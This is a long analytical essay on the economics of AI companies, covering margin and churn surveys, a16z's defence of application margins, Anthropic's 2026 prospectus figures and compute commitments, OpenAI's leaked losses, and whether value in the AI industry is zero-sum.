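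ICONIQ polled about 305 executives again in the second quarter of 2026, and the projections rose slightly, to 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026) attributes the improvement to cheaper inference, better choice of models and larger scale rather than higher prices. The executives were describing their own companies, and the largest gains in both polls are forecasts. The reported gain from 2024 to 2025 was four percentage points, and respondents to the first poll expected another seven the next year.

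Fast-growing AI startups can have low margins. Bessemer Venture Partners' *State of AI 2025* (2025) used data from the firm's own portfolio to divide successful AI startups into "Supernovas" and "Shooting Stars." Supernovas averaged $40 million in annual recurring revenue in their first year and $125 million in their second, while Shooting Stars took four years to reach $103 million. Next Big Teng's *The State of AI 2025* (2025) puts gross margins at about 25% for Supernovas and 60% for Shooting Stars. The Supernova averages describe only ten unusual companies.

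Surveys by the venture firm High Alpha give a much more favorable picture. *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?* (Kuramoto, 2025) compared AI-native companies, defined as those whose products could not work without AI, with companies that used AI as a supporting feature. The median software gross margin was 75% for the AI-native group and 80% for the others. More than 800 companies answered the survey in August and September 2025.

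High Alpha's *Startup Benchmarks Report* (2026), with more than 500 respondents, found no real margin gap between companies with AI at the core of the product and those where AI was a supporting feature. Inference took a median of 5% of revenue in the first group and 2.5% in the second, while other costs of sales took 10.5% and 23.5%. High Alpha concluded that the AI-core companies offset their inference costs by spending less on hosting, support and services. Added together, though, those medians would give the AI-core companies a clear margin advantage, so they probably don't describe the same typical company.

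ICONIQ and High Alpha measured different things. ICONIQ asked about AI products and reported an average, which a few very low margins can pull down. High Alpha asked about software margins and reported a median. Costs also differ greatly between a company that spends 5% of its revenue on inference and a coding tool that sends long jobs to the most expensive models all day. An investor in such a tool would learn more from the tool's inference bills than from either survey.

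### Why studies of churn disagree

The finding that AI-native companies lose most of their revenue within a year comes from ChartMogul, which sells software for tracking subscriptions. Poyar, ChartMogul's analyst-in-residence, used AI to sort 3,500 software companies by their websites into about 2,700 that sell to businesses, 600 that sell to consumers and 200 AI-native companies that sell to either or both. He then compared retention in 2025 at companies with at least $250,000 in annual recurring revenue.

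The median AI-native company had gross retention of 40% and net retention of 48%. Median net retention was 82% for business software and 49% for consumer software. AI-native gross retention rose from 27% in January to 40% in September, and Poyar suspects many of the "AI tourists," people who try each new product and move on, had already left.

Kuramoto reports that in High Alpha's 2025 survey, which Poyar also helped produce, AI-native companies had the same median gross and net retention as companies using AI as a supporting feature. A survey by the venture firm Emergence found the opposite of ChartMogul's result. SaaStr's *AI-Native Companies Are Creating a New Performance Tier* reports that net retention in Emergence's survey was 132% at AI-native companies and 108% at companies that had adopted AI later. The data came from more than 560 companies that sell software to businesses, according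 to Floyd's *Introducing Beyond Benchmarks* (2025).

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of companies had different kinds of customers. Only 2% of High Alpha's respondents sold mainly to consumers, whereas ChartMogul's AI-native group included many cheap products that anyone can buy with a credit card. Poyar's figures by price support this explanation.

| Monthly price of the AI-native product | Gross revenue retention | Net revenue retention |
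|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 23% | 32% |
| $50 to $249 | 45% | 61% |
| More than $250 | 70% | 85% |

The most expensive AI products kept their revenue about as well as ordinary business software. But price doesn't explain everything, because AI products under $50 retained about 20 points less than other software at similar prices, and those from $50 to $249 retained about 15 points less than business software. These groups are small, since Poyar started with about 200 AI-native companies.

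Differences in data collection probably contributed too. High Alpha relied on self-reported figures, while ChartMogul had billing records. In comments on his newsletter Growth Unhinged, Poyar said he had averaged the last three months and scaled the result up to a year. This method exaggerates annual losses if many customers leave early and the rest stay. The gap between the sources also appears outside AI. ChartMogul's median net retention for business software was 82%, whereas High Alpha's 2026 survey reported 103% for companies with subscription or hybrid pricing and 112% for those whose revenue rises with use. An investor comparing a startup with a benchmark therefore needs to know whether the benchmark came from billing records or a survey.

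Customer lifetime value differs between the price groups by much more than price does. Gross retention of 23% a year means losing about 11.5% of revenue a month, while 70% means losing about 2.9%. At a 45% gross margin, a $30-a-month customer with the weaker retention is worth about $117, and a $300-a-month customer with the stronger retention is worth about $4,600. That is 39 times the value at ten times the price, so only the more expensive product can support salespeople.

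Fast growth can make up for weak retention for a while. Kuramoto argues that growth more than compensates AI-native companies for their lower margins, and in High Alpha's data it did. Standard Metrics' *2025 Year in Review* (2026), based on financial data that more than 10,000 startups report to their investors, suggests that the advantage may not last. In the last quarter of 2025, the median AI company with $1 million to $20 million in annualized revenue was growing at 73%, against 39% for other companies. Above $20 million, the medians were 30% for AI companies and 27% for others. Many of the larger companies predate the current AI boom, so today's fast-growing startups may do better when they reach that size. But a growth investor who pays extra for a typical large AI company can't assume that its growth will make up for a weak margin.

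### Patient for growth and impatient for profit

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard professor known for his work on innovation, gave a more general reason to ask about profit early. In *The Innovator's Solution*, he and Michael Raynor advised investors in a new business to be patient for growth and impatient for profit. They called money with those expectations "good money" and money with the opposite expectations "bad money."

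McDonald (2026) explains in *When good money goes bad* why they thought the order mattered. A company that needs a profit soon has to find out quickly whether customers will pay a real price, and it keeps its costs low while it does. A company under pressure to grow pursues the largest and most obvious markets, where rich competitors are investing too. It takes on costs before it has the revenue to cover them, which then limits its choices. A startup spending $1 million a year can build on a $2 million niche, but one spending $50 million has to ignore that niche even if its product works best there.

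McDonald, who worked with Christensen, accepts that a company may be right to get big quickly when each user makes the product more valuable to others and customers find it hard to leave. He believes this is much rarer than founders claim, but he gives no figures. He says Amazon, the usual counterexample, had a way to make a profit early on and chose growth instead. He asks whether any company that loses money could become profitable if it had to.

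Investors can answer that question with unit economics. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers who each pay $100 a month, and it spends $500,000 a month on research and administration and $600,000 on marketing. With a 75% gross margin, it earns $750,000 in gross profit and loses $350,000 a month. If its investors stopped funding it, it could end its marketing and make $250,000 a month. With a 45% margin, it would earn $450,000 in gross profit and still lose $50,000 a month after ending its marketing. Even with the 75% margin, high churn would shorten the time the company stayed profitable, because it would no longer be replacing the customers who left.

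Christensen's rule suits application companies, which can rent a model and start small. It is harder to apply to a foundation-model company that must spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it has anything to sell, because an investor impatient for profit would never fund one. The rule still identifies a risk for investors who do, which is that the company may survive only while capital is plentiful, a condition it can't control. McDonald has noticed that his business students love the theory when capital is scarce and hate it when capital is plentiful.

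### Andreessen Horowitz's reply to the margin critics

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in application companies, defended their margins in *Questioning Margins is a Boring Cliché* in August 2025. The firm responds to five criticisms but gives almost no figures, though data from other sources are relevant to several of its answers.

According to a16z, companies that sell a product at a fixed monthly price begin with generous plans, then add limits and charges for heavy use, and send easy requests to cheaper models. This counters the criticism that such products will always have low margins. In later ICONIQ polls, the share of companies charging by consumption rose from 35% to 42% in six months, and SaaStr reports that 84% of those companies pass at least some inference costs on to customers.

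The firm also said that many leading applications kept growing strongly after introducing limits, but it named no company and gave no growth rate. Margins can also improve without reaching those of ordinary software. Casado and Bornstein wrote in 2020 that AI's variable costs would fall without approaching zero, and the 59% margin that ICONIQ's respondents project for 2027 is within the range the two observed at the time.

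Another criticism is that unprofitable users will drag down the whole business indefinitely. a16z replied, as Casado later did, that the heaviest users cause much of the cost, and added that limiting them usually loses little revenue. The arithmetic works if costs are that concentrated, as in the example of the $20 subscriptions, but a16z published no distribution of costs by user. It also said that companies have profitable business plans that outsiders can't see in the data, which may be true, but outsiders can't check it. Limiting the heaviest users is also in some tension with a16z's argument that individual users bring the product into their workplaces, because the heaviest users may be the most likely to do so. A company that drives them away could lose larger contracts later.

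The best public evidence concerns the claim that application companies are at the mercy of model suppliers. a16z said there was no monopoly and that the cost of inference had fallen by a factor of 10 to more than 100 in 18 months, depending on the benchmark. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of about 13 a year, from the research group Epoch AI, or 10, from a16z itself. Over 18 months, those rates compound to factors of about 47 and 32, well within a16z's range.

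Cheaper capability doesn't guarantee cheaper products. If the price per token falls by 90% but a task now uses 15 times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. The post conceded that the newest models usually cost more than their predecessors. Compute can also become more expensive, and *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that this was happening in November 2026.

a16z was right that customers could move quickly between suppliers. Among the companies ICONIQ surveyed, the share using Anthropic rose from 51% to 81% in six months, and the average company used 3.3 suppliers. But if models have become as sticky as Casado said a year later, application companies have less bargaining power than the post suggested.

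OnlyCFO, replying partly to a16z, raised the better objection that falling costs help competitors too. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $60 to deliver. If the cost drops to $10 and the price holds, the gross margin rises from 40% to 90%. If competitors force the price down to $20, the margin still rises to 50%, but gross profit per customer falls from $40 to $10. Suppliers have made cuts this large before. Bain Capital Ventures says that in December 2023 the price of running one open-weight Mistral model fell from $2 to $0.24 per million tokens within days. It calculated that an application company's margin could rise from 60% to 78% as a result, assuming its other costs stayed constant. The calculation also holds the application's price constant, although every competitor could buy the same cheap tokens.

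An application company's ability to hold its price depends on whether its product is, as critics say, a thin wrapper that adds little to someone else's model. a16z answered that application companies have information a model supplier lacks. The maker of a coding tool, for example, can see whether a programmer kept the code the tool wrote, and can use that information to train a better model of its own. The post gave no measurements, but Harvey's recovery is a later example of a company improving its margin by building a model. ICONIQ's respondents have moved in that direction too, with 58% adapting the models they use, according to SaaStr. This is good evidence that application companies can cut their costs, but neither example shows prices holding after a competitor launches a similar product, which would be evidence that they can charge more.

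The remaining criticism is that subsidies create demand that will disappear when prices rise. a16z told investors to look at how many users start paying, how many bring the product to their employers, and whether cohorts stay and spend more. Those are largely the growth investor's own tests, and a16z accepted that a company with permanently low margins should have a lower valuation. OnlyCFO likewise thinks a low early margin can be either a sign of weakness or a reasonable way to win customers. Notable Capital, which invests in infrastructure software, goes further and sometimes treats low margins with fast growth as a good sign.

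According to the post, the leading applications pass these tests, but it includes no cohort data. In ChartMogul's billing records, the median AI-native company kept 40% of its revenue over a year. The leading companies may well do much better, and an investor considering one of them can ask for its customer file.

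## Whether the losses of Anthropic and OpenAI build something lasting

The two largest foundation-model companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, spend much of their money on models they have not yet released. Investors who look at the same figures reach different conclusions, largely because they disagree about whether training is an investment or a recurring cost. It is an investment, like building a factory, if a model keeps earning money for years, but a recurring cost if customers would leave unless they got a better model every few months.

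### Counting by the model and by the year

Suppose a company spends $1 billion in its first year training a model. In the second year the model brings in $3 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so the company gains $1 billion over the model's life. But that year the company also spends $3 billion training a larger model, so it reports a $1 billion loss. Both figures are correct, because the gain covers one model from start to finish and the loss covers everything the company did that year.

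The outcome depends on how well the second model sells and whether the company trains a third. The table assumes that serving always costs one-third of revenue and that a third model would cost $9 billion.

| Third year | Revenue | Serving | Training | Result for the year | Total since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model sells well, training stops | $9 billion | $3 billion | None | +$6 billion | +$4 billion |
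| Second model sells well, training continues | $9 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion | −$5 billion |
| Second model sells no better than the first, training stops | $3 billion | $1 billion | None | +$2 billion | Zero |
| Second model sells no better than the first, training continues | $3 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | −$7 billion | −$9 billion |

A company that stops after a success makes $4 billion in total if it sells the second model for only one year. If it keeps selling that model and its annual profit halves each year as customers gradually leave, it eventually makes another $6 billion. If a competitor takes all the customers at once, the company makes nothing more.

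When the second model disappoints, it falls short of the $4.5 billion of revenue it needed to break even and loses $1 billion over its life, which cancels the gain on the first. The bottom row is much worse because the company has committed to the third model before learning how the second would sell. The company then needs $7 billion of new money when investors have the best reason to refuse.

Neither way of counting shows how much the company must spend on training to keep its current revenue. If $1 billion a year is enough to hold revenue at $3 billion, the company can earn $1 billion a year whenever it stops expanding, and its earlier losses paid for growth. If competitors improve so quickly that it must spend $3 billion a year to hold the same revenue, it loses $1 billion a year.

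Casado's worry about "borrowing against the future" is closer to the more pessimistic reading. He told Latent Space in February 2026 that model companies generally have a positive gross margin against the cost of their last model and a negative one against the cost of the next. He is using "gross margin" loosely, since companies normally record training as research, which gross margin excludes.

As a minimum condition for solvency, he also said that a model costing $1 billion to train must bring in more than $1 billion from inference. The real threshold is higher, $1.5 billion in the example above, because serving the model also costs money.

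Alessio, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that if an older model stayed good enough for certain tasks, its owner could spread the training cost over more years. But he said there was "no old model" of that kind at the time. Wang recalled that GPT-4 had led the field for nine or ten months, which she called a long time.

### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic's accounts provide the first detailed test of Casado's description. The company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, with the American securities regulator on October 26. A week later it filed an amendment with unaudited third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compares the amendment with the original. The table combines Rijo's figures with those in *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. The first-quarter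 figures for compute and operating result are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

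Casado's description fitted Anthropic when he gave it. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The description no longer fitted by the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made an operating profit after all operating costs, including research on unreleased models. Its customers were therefore covering the cost of the next model as well as the last one.

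The third quarter was less encouraging. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter, but compute costs rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Between the first and second quarters, they had risen by about 32 cents for each additional dollar.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the operating loss. It had bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and it had recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Those charges have almost no bearing on whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of AI, but the spending on short-term compute is directly relevant.

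Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which excludes those donations and the shares it gives employees. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this margin fell from 19% to 15%. The adjusted profit was $2.5 billion, which implies that the company excluded about $1 billion of employee shares. Those shares use no cash, but they dilute the other owners, so an investor shouldn't ignore them.

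Anthropic's cash flow was better than its operating result. Operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. In the first half, the company spent just $482 million on buildings and equipment because cloud companies owned most of the machines it used.

### A $104 billion loss that was mostly not spending

Anthropic lost $104 billion in nine months on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). About $94 billion of that loss was an accounting charge related to its financing rather than its operations. The charge arose mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

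Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value triples, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss because it owes the noteholder that much more. This loss grows with the company's valuation, even if the company has paid nothing and its sales and costs have not changed.

In the third quarter, these revaluations made up $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss. Over nine months, the operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Other items below the operating line, where companies report items like interest and tax, added $8.5 billion. Investors should want that $8.5 billion explained, but the $94 billion is not evidence that Anthropic sells its models at a loss.

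When notes convert, existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. They agreed to this when Anthropic issued the notes, though, and the dilution is not evidence of whether training is profitable.

### A gross margin of 85% or 45%

Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) estimated from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44%. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* gave the same estimate and said the margin had to reach 70%. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, then reported from the accounts that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of the year. With revenue of $16.3 billion, its gross margin was 85%. Palazzolo presented this figure as a challenge to doubters in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

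Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense in those six months was about $8.9 billion. If you count all of it as a cost of serving customers, the margin is 45%, very close to the earlier estimates. The remaining $6.5 billion of compute went mainly to research and to Anthropic's own use of Claude. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute, but that is more than all the compute Anthropic paid for, so the figure probably includes other research costs such as salaries.)

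Investors who disagree about training will use different margins. One who thinks a model's value lasts will exclude research costs and use the 85% margin. One who thinks customers stay only for the next model will include those costs and use the 45% margin. The 45% is too low if some of the research is for products that will attract new customers, and the 85% is too high if Anthropic would lose its current customers without the research.

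The 85% gross margin also depends on how Anthropic accounts for the fees it pays to cloud companies that sell Claude for it. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic books them as sales and marketing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who put the effect of leaving these fees out of revenue at 6% to 10%. If Anthropic counted fees of that size as a cost of serving customers, its gross margin would be 75% to 79%, which would still match good ordinary software companies.

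### Customers who spend more and can leave

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were paying roughly nine times as much. The benchmarks for business software discussed earlier ranged from 82% to 132%.

A figure this high mostly reflects how little those customers had been buying. A customer that gave a coding tool to ten programmers as a trial and later extended it to 90 would contribute a net retention of 900%, but it can make that change only once. The figure can also hide departures, which gross retention would show. If customers who had provided half of the revenue left, the others would have to spend 18 times as much as before to reach 900%.

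Large accounts provide most of Anthropic's revenue. Tully reports that about 11,900 customers were each paying the company more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year before. Together they provided $26.1 billion over the previous 12 months, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest provided about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, so it must have been about 29% in the first half.

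A growth investor would probably accept this much concentration in such a young company. The contracts are more worrying, because customers who pay by usage provided 79% of revenue in the first nine months, and Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Some of the largest buyers of models have a reason to switch providers, because their products compete with Anthropic's own. Sacra cites a Forbes report that one of them, the contract-review company Spellbook, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Casado argued earlier that a model company with enough capital could take over its customers' markets. Spellbook's response shows that a model company that tries this may lose those customers' spending to a competitor.

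Anthropic may also have to give up some revenue. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms.

### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $475 billion to $895 billion. The October prospectus left the total blank, so journalists and analysts added up the contracts they could find, and they didn't all include the same ones. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rounded its total to $800 billion.

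| Published | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 26, by Kahn | At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from major partners |
| October 26, by Kahn | Up to $750 billion | The same, plus leases of chips |
| October 27, by Tully | $630 billion | Seven agreements for infrastructure services and equipment leases |
| October 28, by Mowshowitz | About $800 billion | Compute commitments, rounded |
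| November 2, by Anthropic | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |

So Anthropic did not add hundreds of billions of dollars of spending in a week. Its commitment to Google's cloud service, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings. The $895.4 billion is the best single total because it comes from the company and has the widest scope.

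Even so, Anthropic could end up paying less or more than the $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it belongs to arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, which leaves about $682 billion. Tully's smaller figure of $441 billion is the non-cancellable part of the seven agreements he counted. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed dollar amount. Added to the full $895.4 billion, that would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

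About $69.8 billion of the payments is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

### Long contracts for compute, short ones for customers

At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue. That is about a fifth of what the company has promised to spend in the following year alone. Some of its compute contracts are take-or-pay, so it owes the money whether or not it uses the machines.

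The company in the two-model example could stop training after a success and keep the profit. Under these contracts, if Anthropic stopped training, it would still have to pay for much of the compute it had reserved for training. It could use the machines to serve more customers, or perhaps find someone else to rent them, but a fall in demand for AI would make both harder.

Long contracts can improve Anthropic's margin when demand holds up. If the $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter had cost a third less under multi-year contracts, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion instead of a loss. But it can stop renting short-term machines when customers leave, so it would lose more under long contracts if demand fell.

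The accounts give a rough idea of how much Anthropic must grow to meet its commitments. At its third-quarter pace, it takes in about $68 billion a year. Its costs other than compute, excluding donations and employee shares, are about $18.5 billion a year. If revenue and these costs stayed flat, it would fall short by about $20 billion in the first year. Its commitments average $116 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, so the shortfall would grow to about $67 billion a year. The $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments would run out around mid-2029.

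This assumes that Anthropic ends no contracts and raises no money, although Tully expected its planned share offering to bring in another $100 billion. It also treats every commitment as cash paid evenly over the period. The shortfall would disappear at revenue of about $135 billion a year, twice the third-quarter pace. That is a modest target for a company that grew by 47% in one quarter. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had already reached $80 billion by the end of October.

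Lower prices make the target harder to reach. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% rather than 47%. Kahn reports that the company is trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, in exchange for lower prices. These contracts would reduce its margin but make its revenue as predictable as its costs.

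Anthropic's suppliers are also financing some of the spending. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes from the chip company Broadcom that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the full $42 billion stayed outstanding for five years, Anthropic would owe about $65 billion. Arrangements like this leave Anthropic with more cash now but less later, so an investor should look at cash flow and debt together.

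Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so the money could be unavailable when Anthropic needs it most.

Capital spending will probably rise too. Anthropic has begun to buy chips and equip data centers that other companies operate, and equipment accounts for around 80% of a data center's cost, according to Tully. Nolan reports that the company expects this capacity to replace its expensive short-term compute. If it does, operating margins should improve, but half-year capital spending will no longer be as low as $482 million.

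### OpenAI's leaked figures

OpenAI had published no comparable accounts when Anthropic filed, so outsiders have relied on leaks. The fullest set covers 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, explains that the writer Ed Zitron obtained the figures from OpenAI's audited accounts and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

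OpenAI's net loss was $60.4 billion. As at Anthropic, most of the difference between the net loss and the operating loss came from changes in the value of financing instruments, so the operating loss is the better measure of what OpenAI spent to grow. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's compute. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so it gets some of its investment back as sales.

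The Information reported that OpenAI had revenue of roughly $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about minus 122% in the first quarter of 2026, figures that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* repeats. They imply an operating loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic lost $1.7 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion in the same quarter, a margin of minus 35%. The OpenAI figures are unaudited, and the two companies may define operating loss differently, but the differences would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than $5 billion.

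Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently, so their revenue figures can't be compared directly. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, the cloud company keeps $30, and the model costs $15 to serve. If the model company counts gross revenue, it records $100 of sales and lists the $30 as an expense. If it counts net revenue, it records $70. It has $55 left either way, which is 55% of gross revenue but 79% of net revenue.

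Anthropic counts the full amount of some partner sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can come to different conclusions about which method to use. The choice depends on which party controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

In September 2026, Axios compared run-rate revenue of more than $65 billion at Anthropic with more than $40 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic reports revenue gross, and counting it net, as OpenAI does for sales through partners, would reduce the figure by 6% to 10%, leaving Anthropic $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. Counting OpenAI's revenue gross instead could narrow the gap by more. According to Futurum Group, OpenAI records only about 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend through partners. If $2 billion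 of its $40 billion came from such sales, gross counting would raise that portion to $10 billion and the total to $48 billion.

The choice of counting method doesn't change OpenAI's losses, because it changes revenue and expenses by the same amount. Muppidi reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that OpenAI's server costs had grown faster than its revenue. To judge whether OpenAI resembles the growing company in the example or the one that must spend $3 billion to stand still, an investor would need to know how much of the server spending went to serving customers and how much to training, which the annual totals don't show.

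### What each kind of investor can claim

Someone who invests for strategic value can point to how little cash Anthropic has used. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had used a net $10 billion or so to build a company with $17 billion of revenue in a quarter. That is strong evidence that the earlier losses built a real business, but weaker evidence that Anthropic controls a layer of the technology, since a company with such control would have less need to cut prices.

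By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had positive cash flow, a high gross margin on serving customers and an operating profit, so balance-sheet investors can claim that it now passes their tests. It would have failed them a year earlier, when its operations were using up cash. Waiting was expensive, because the company's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026.

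Their objection to Anthropic is now more about price and commitments than losses. PitchBook estimated that the $965 billion valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, five to almost seven times the third-quarter pace. The older objection about losses still applies to OpenAI. Its backers can say it is building something as valuable as Anthropic did, but in the leaked figures, what customers paid did not yet cover the cost.

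Anthropic's third quarter also offers some evidence on whether customers stay when a competitor has the better model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled because users disliked several of its new models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, the slower growth shows how much Anthropic depends on continued research, which is a reason to treat at least part of training as a recurring cost. But revenue still rose by 47%, which would be unlikely if customers left as soon as a better model appeared. A weak period lasting a year, after most customers had finished expanding their use of AI, would be a much harder test of whether they stay.

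## Whether one investor's or company's gain is another's loss

The customers behind Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 might otherwise have paid OpenAI, an application company or nobody. People who call AI a zero-sum business assume that most of the money would have gone to someone else. Casado and Wang reject that assumption. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Martin Casado* quotes Casado as saying in his July 2025 interview with 20VC that "there's only been one sin and that one sin is zero sum thinking."

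He and Wang had made the same case two months earlier in a16z's *Where Value Will Accrue in AI* (2025), a talk at the firm's annual meeting for limited partners. Limited partners are more likely to commit money to a large fund if they believe many AI companies can succeed at once.

### What zero-sum means

In game theory, a situation is zero-sum if the participants' gains and losses add up to zero whatever they do. Poker among friends is an example, because every dollar one player wins comes from another. Dividing a fixed $100 of sales between two companies works the same way, because an extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other.

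A situation is positive-sum if the participants can increase the total, but some of them may still lose. Suppose two companies each sell $50 of software. If the market grows to $150 and one company's sales rise to $110, the other's fall to $40, even though the total has risen by half. Market growth is therefore weak evidence of how any one company in it is doing.

Investors use "zero-sum" for three different claims about AI:

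- Layers compete for profit, so a dollar more for model companies is a dollar less for chip, cloud or application companies.
- Rivals exclude each other, so one model company's success prevents another's.
- Investors compete for a fixed stock of good deals, so a fund that gets into one keeps another fund out.

Any of these can be true while the others are false.

### How the layers share a customer's payment

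At any moment, the layers divide a fixed amount of customer spending. Suppose a customer pays an application company $100 a month. The application company pays $40 of that to a model company, which pays $25 to a cloud company. If the model company raises its price by $10 and the customer's bill stays the same, the application company keeps $10 less. Payments between layers are large. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $58 on compute for every $100 of revenue.

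If the number of customers triples over time, the application company in the example is better off even after the price increase, because it keeps $50 from each of three customers instead of $60 from one. This is the growth Casado has in mind. In 20VC's summary, he complains that people keep asking whether a layer has margins or is defensible, although every layer has gained value. Buteau also quotes him as saying "Every layer has winners," which is a weaker claim, since a layer can have a few winners and hundreds of failures.

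Some application companies have already lost their market to other layers. In TechCrunch's *What Sequoia sees coming next, with Roelof Botha* (2025), Botha gave the example of AI copywriting startups. They had formed their own category two or three years earlier, but by October 2025 he thought it had disappeared. General models could write the copy, and software companies such as HubSpot and Salesforce had added the feature to products their customers already used.

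Defenders of the positive-sum view often compare AI with cloud software. In *The Race to Capture Value* (2023), Lauten and George, who both work at Andreessen Horowitz, studied the revenue of 262 public companies that sell software to businesses. The table uses their figures, with the 2003 split calculated from their estimate of 70% infrastructure and 30% applications.

| Annual revenue | 2003 | 2023 | Growth |
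|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | $99 billion | $587 billion | 5.9 times |
| Infrastructure | About $69 billion | $356 billion | About 5 times |
| Applications | About $30 billion | $231 billion | About 8 times |
| Companies already public in 2002 | $99 billion | $323 billion | 3.3 times |
| Companies that went public later | None | $264 billion | |

Both layers grew several times over, and so did the older companies as a group, even though newer ones took 45% of the market. This is good evidence that one layer can grow without reducing another's growth. The totals somewhat overstate the growth because they can count the same money twice. If an application company collects $100 and pays $30 of it to a cloud company, the two together report $130 of revenue.

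The older companies' growth was also very uneven. Amazon and Microsoft were both public long before 2002, and their cloud platforms had revenue of roughly $146 billion in 2023, based on the market shares that Lauten and George give. Without that, the older companies' revenue grew from $99 billion to about $177 billion in 20 years, or 3% a year, little more than inflation. An investor who bought shares in a typical software company in 2003, expecting the cloud to enlarge the whole market, would have been right about the market but might have earned very little.

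### When a model company competes with its own customers

Application companies are most exposed when the supplier of their model also sells a rival product. Suppose the computing for a coding tool costs the model company $10 per user each month. The model company charges the tool's maker $30, a gross margin of 67%. The maker spends another $5 per user on its own software and support, so it needs to charge at least $35 to break even.

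Now the model company launches its own coding tool, which also costs $5 per user on top of the computing. It can charge $20 and still make $5, while the independent maker would lose $15 per user at that price. With investors' money, the model company could even charge $12 for its tool and raise the price of the model to $40. The squeeze that Casado described to Latent Space would work this way.

The squeeze also costs the model company money. It was making $20 a month on each user of the independent tool but makes only $5 on a user who switches to its own $20 product, a loss of $15. It can recover the loss by attracting many new users or by raising the price later. It also gains if the independent maker was about to move to another supplier, because it then makes $5 a month per user instead of nothing. Competition among model companies therefore helps application companies by keeping model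 prices down, but it also gives each model company a stronger reason to sell directly to users.

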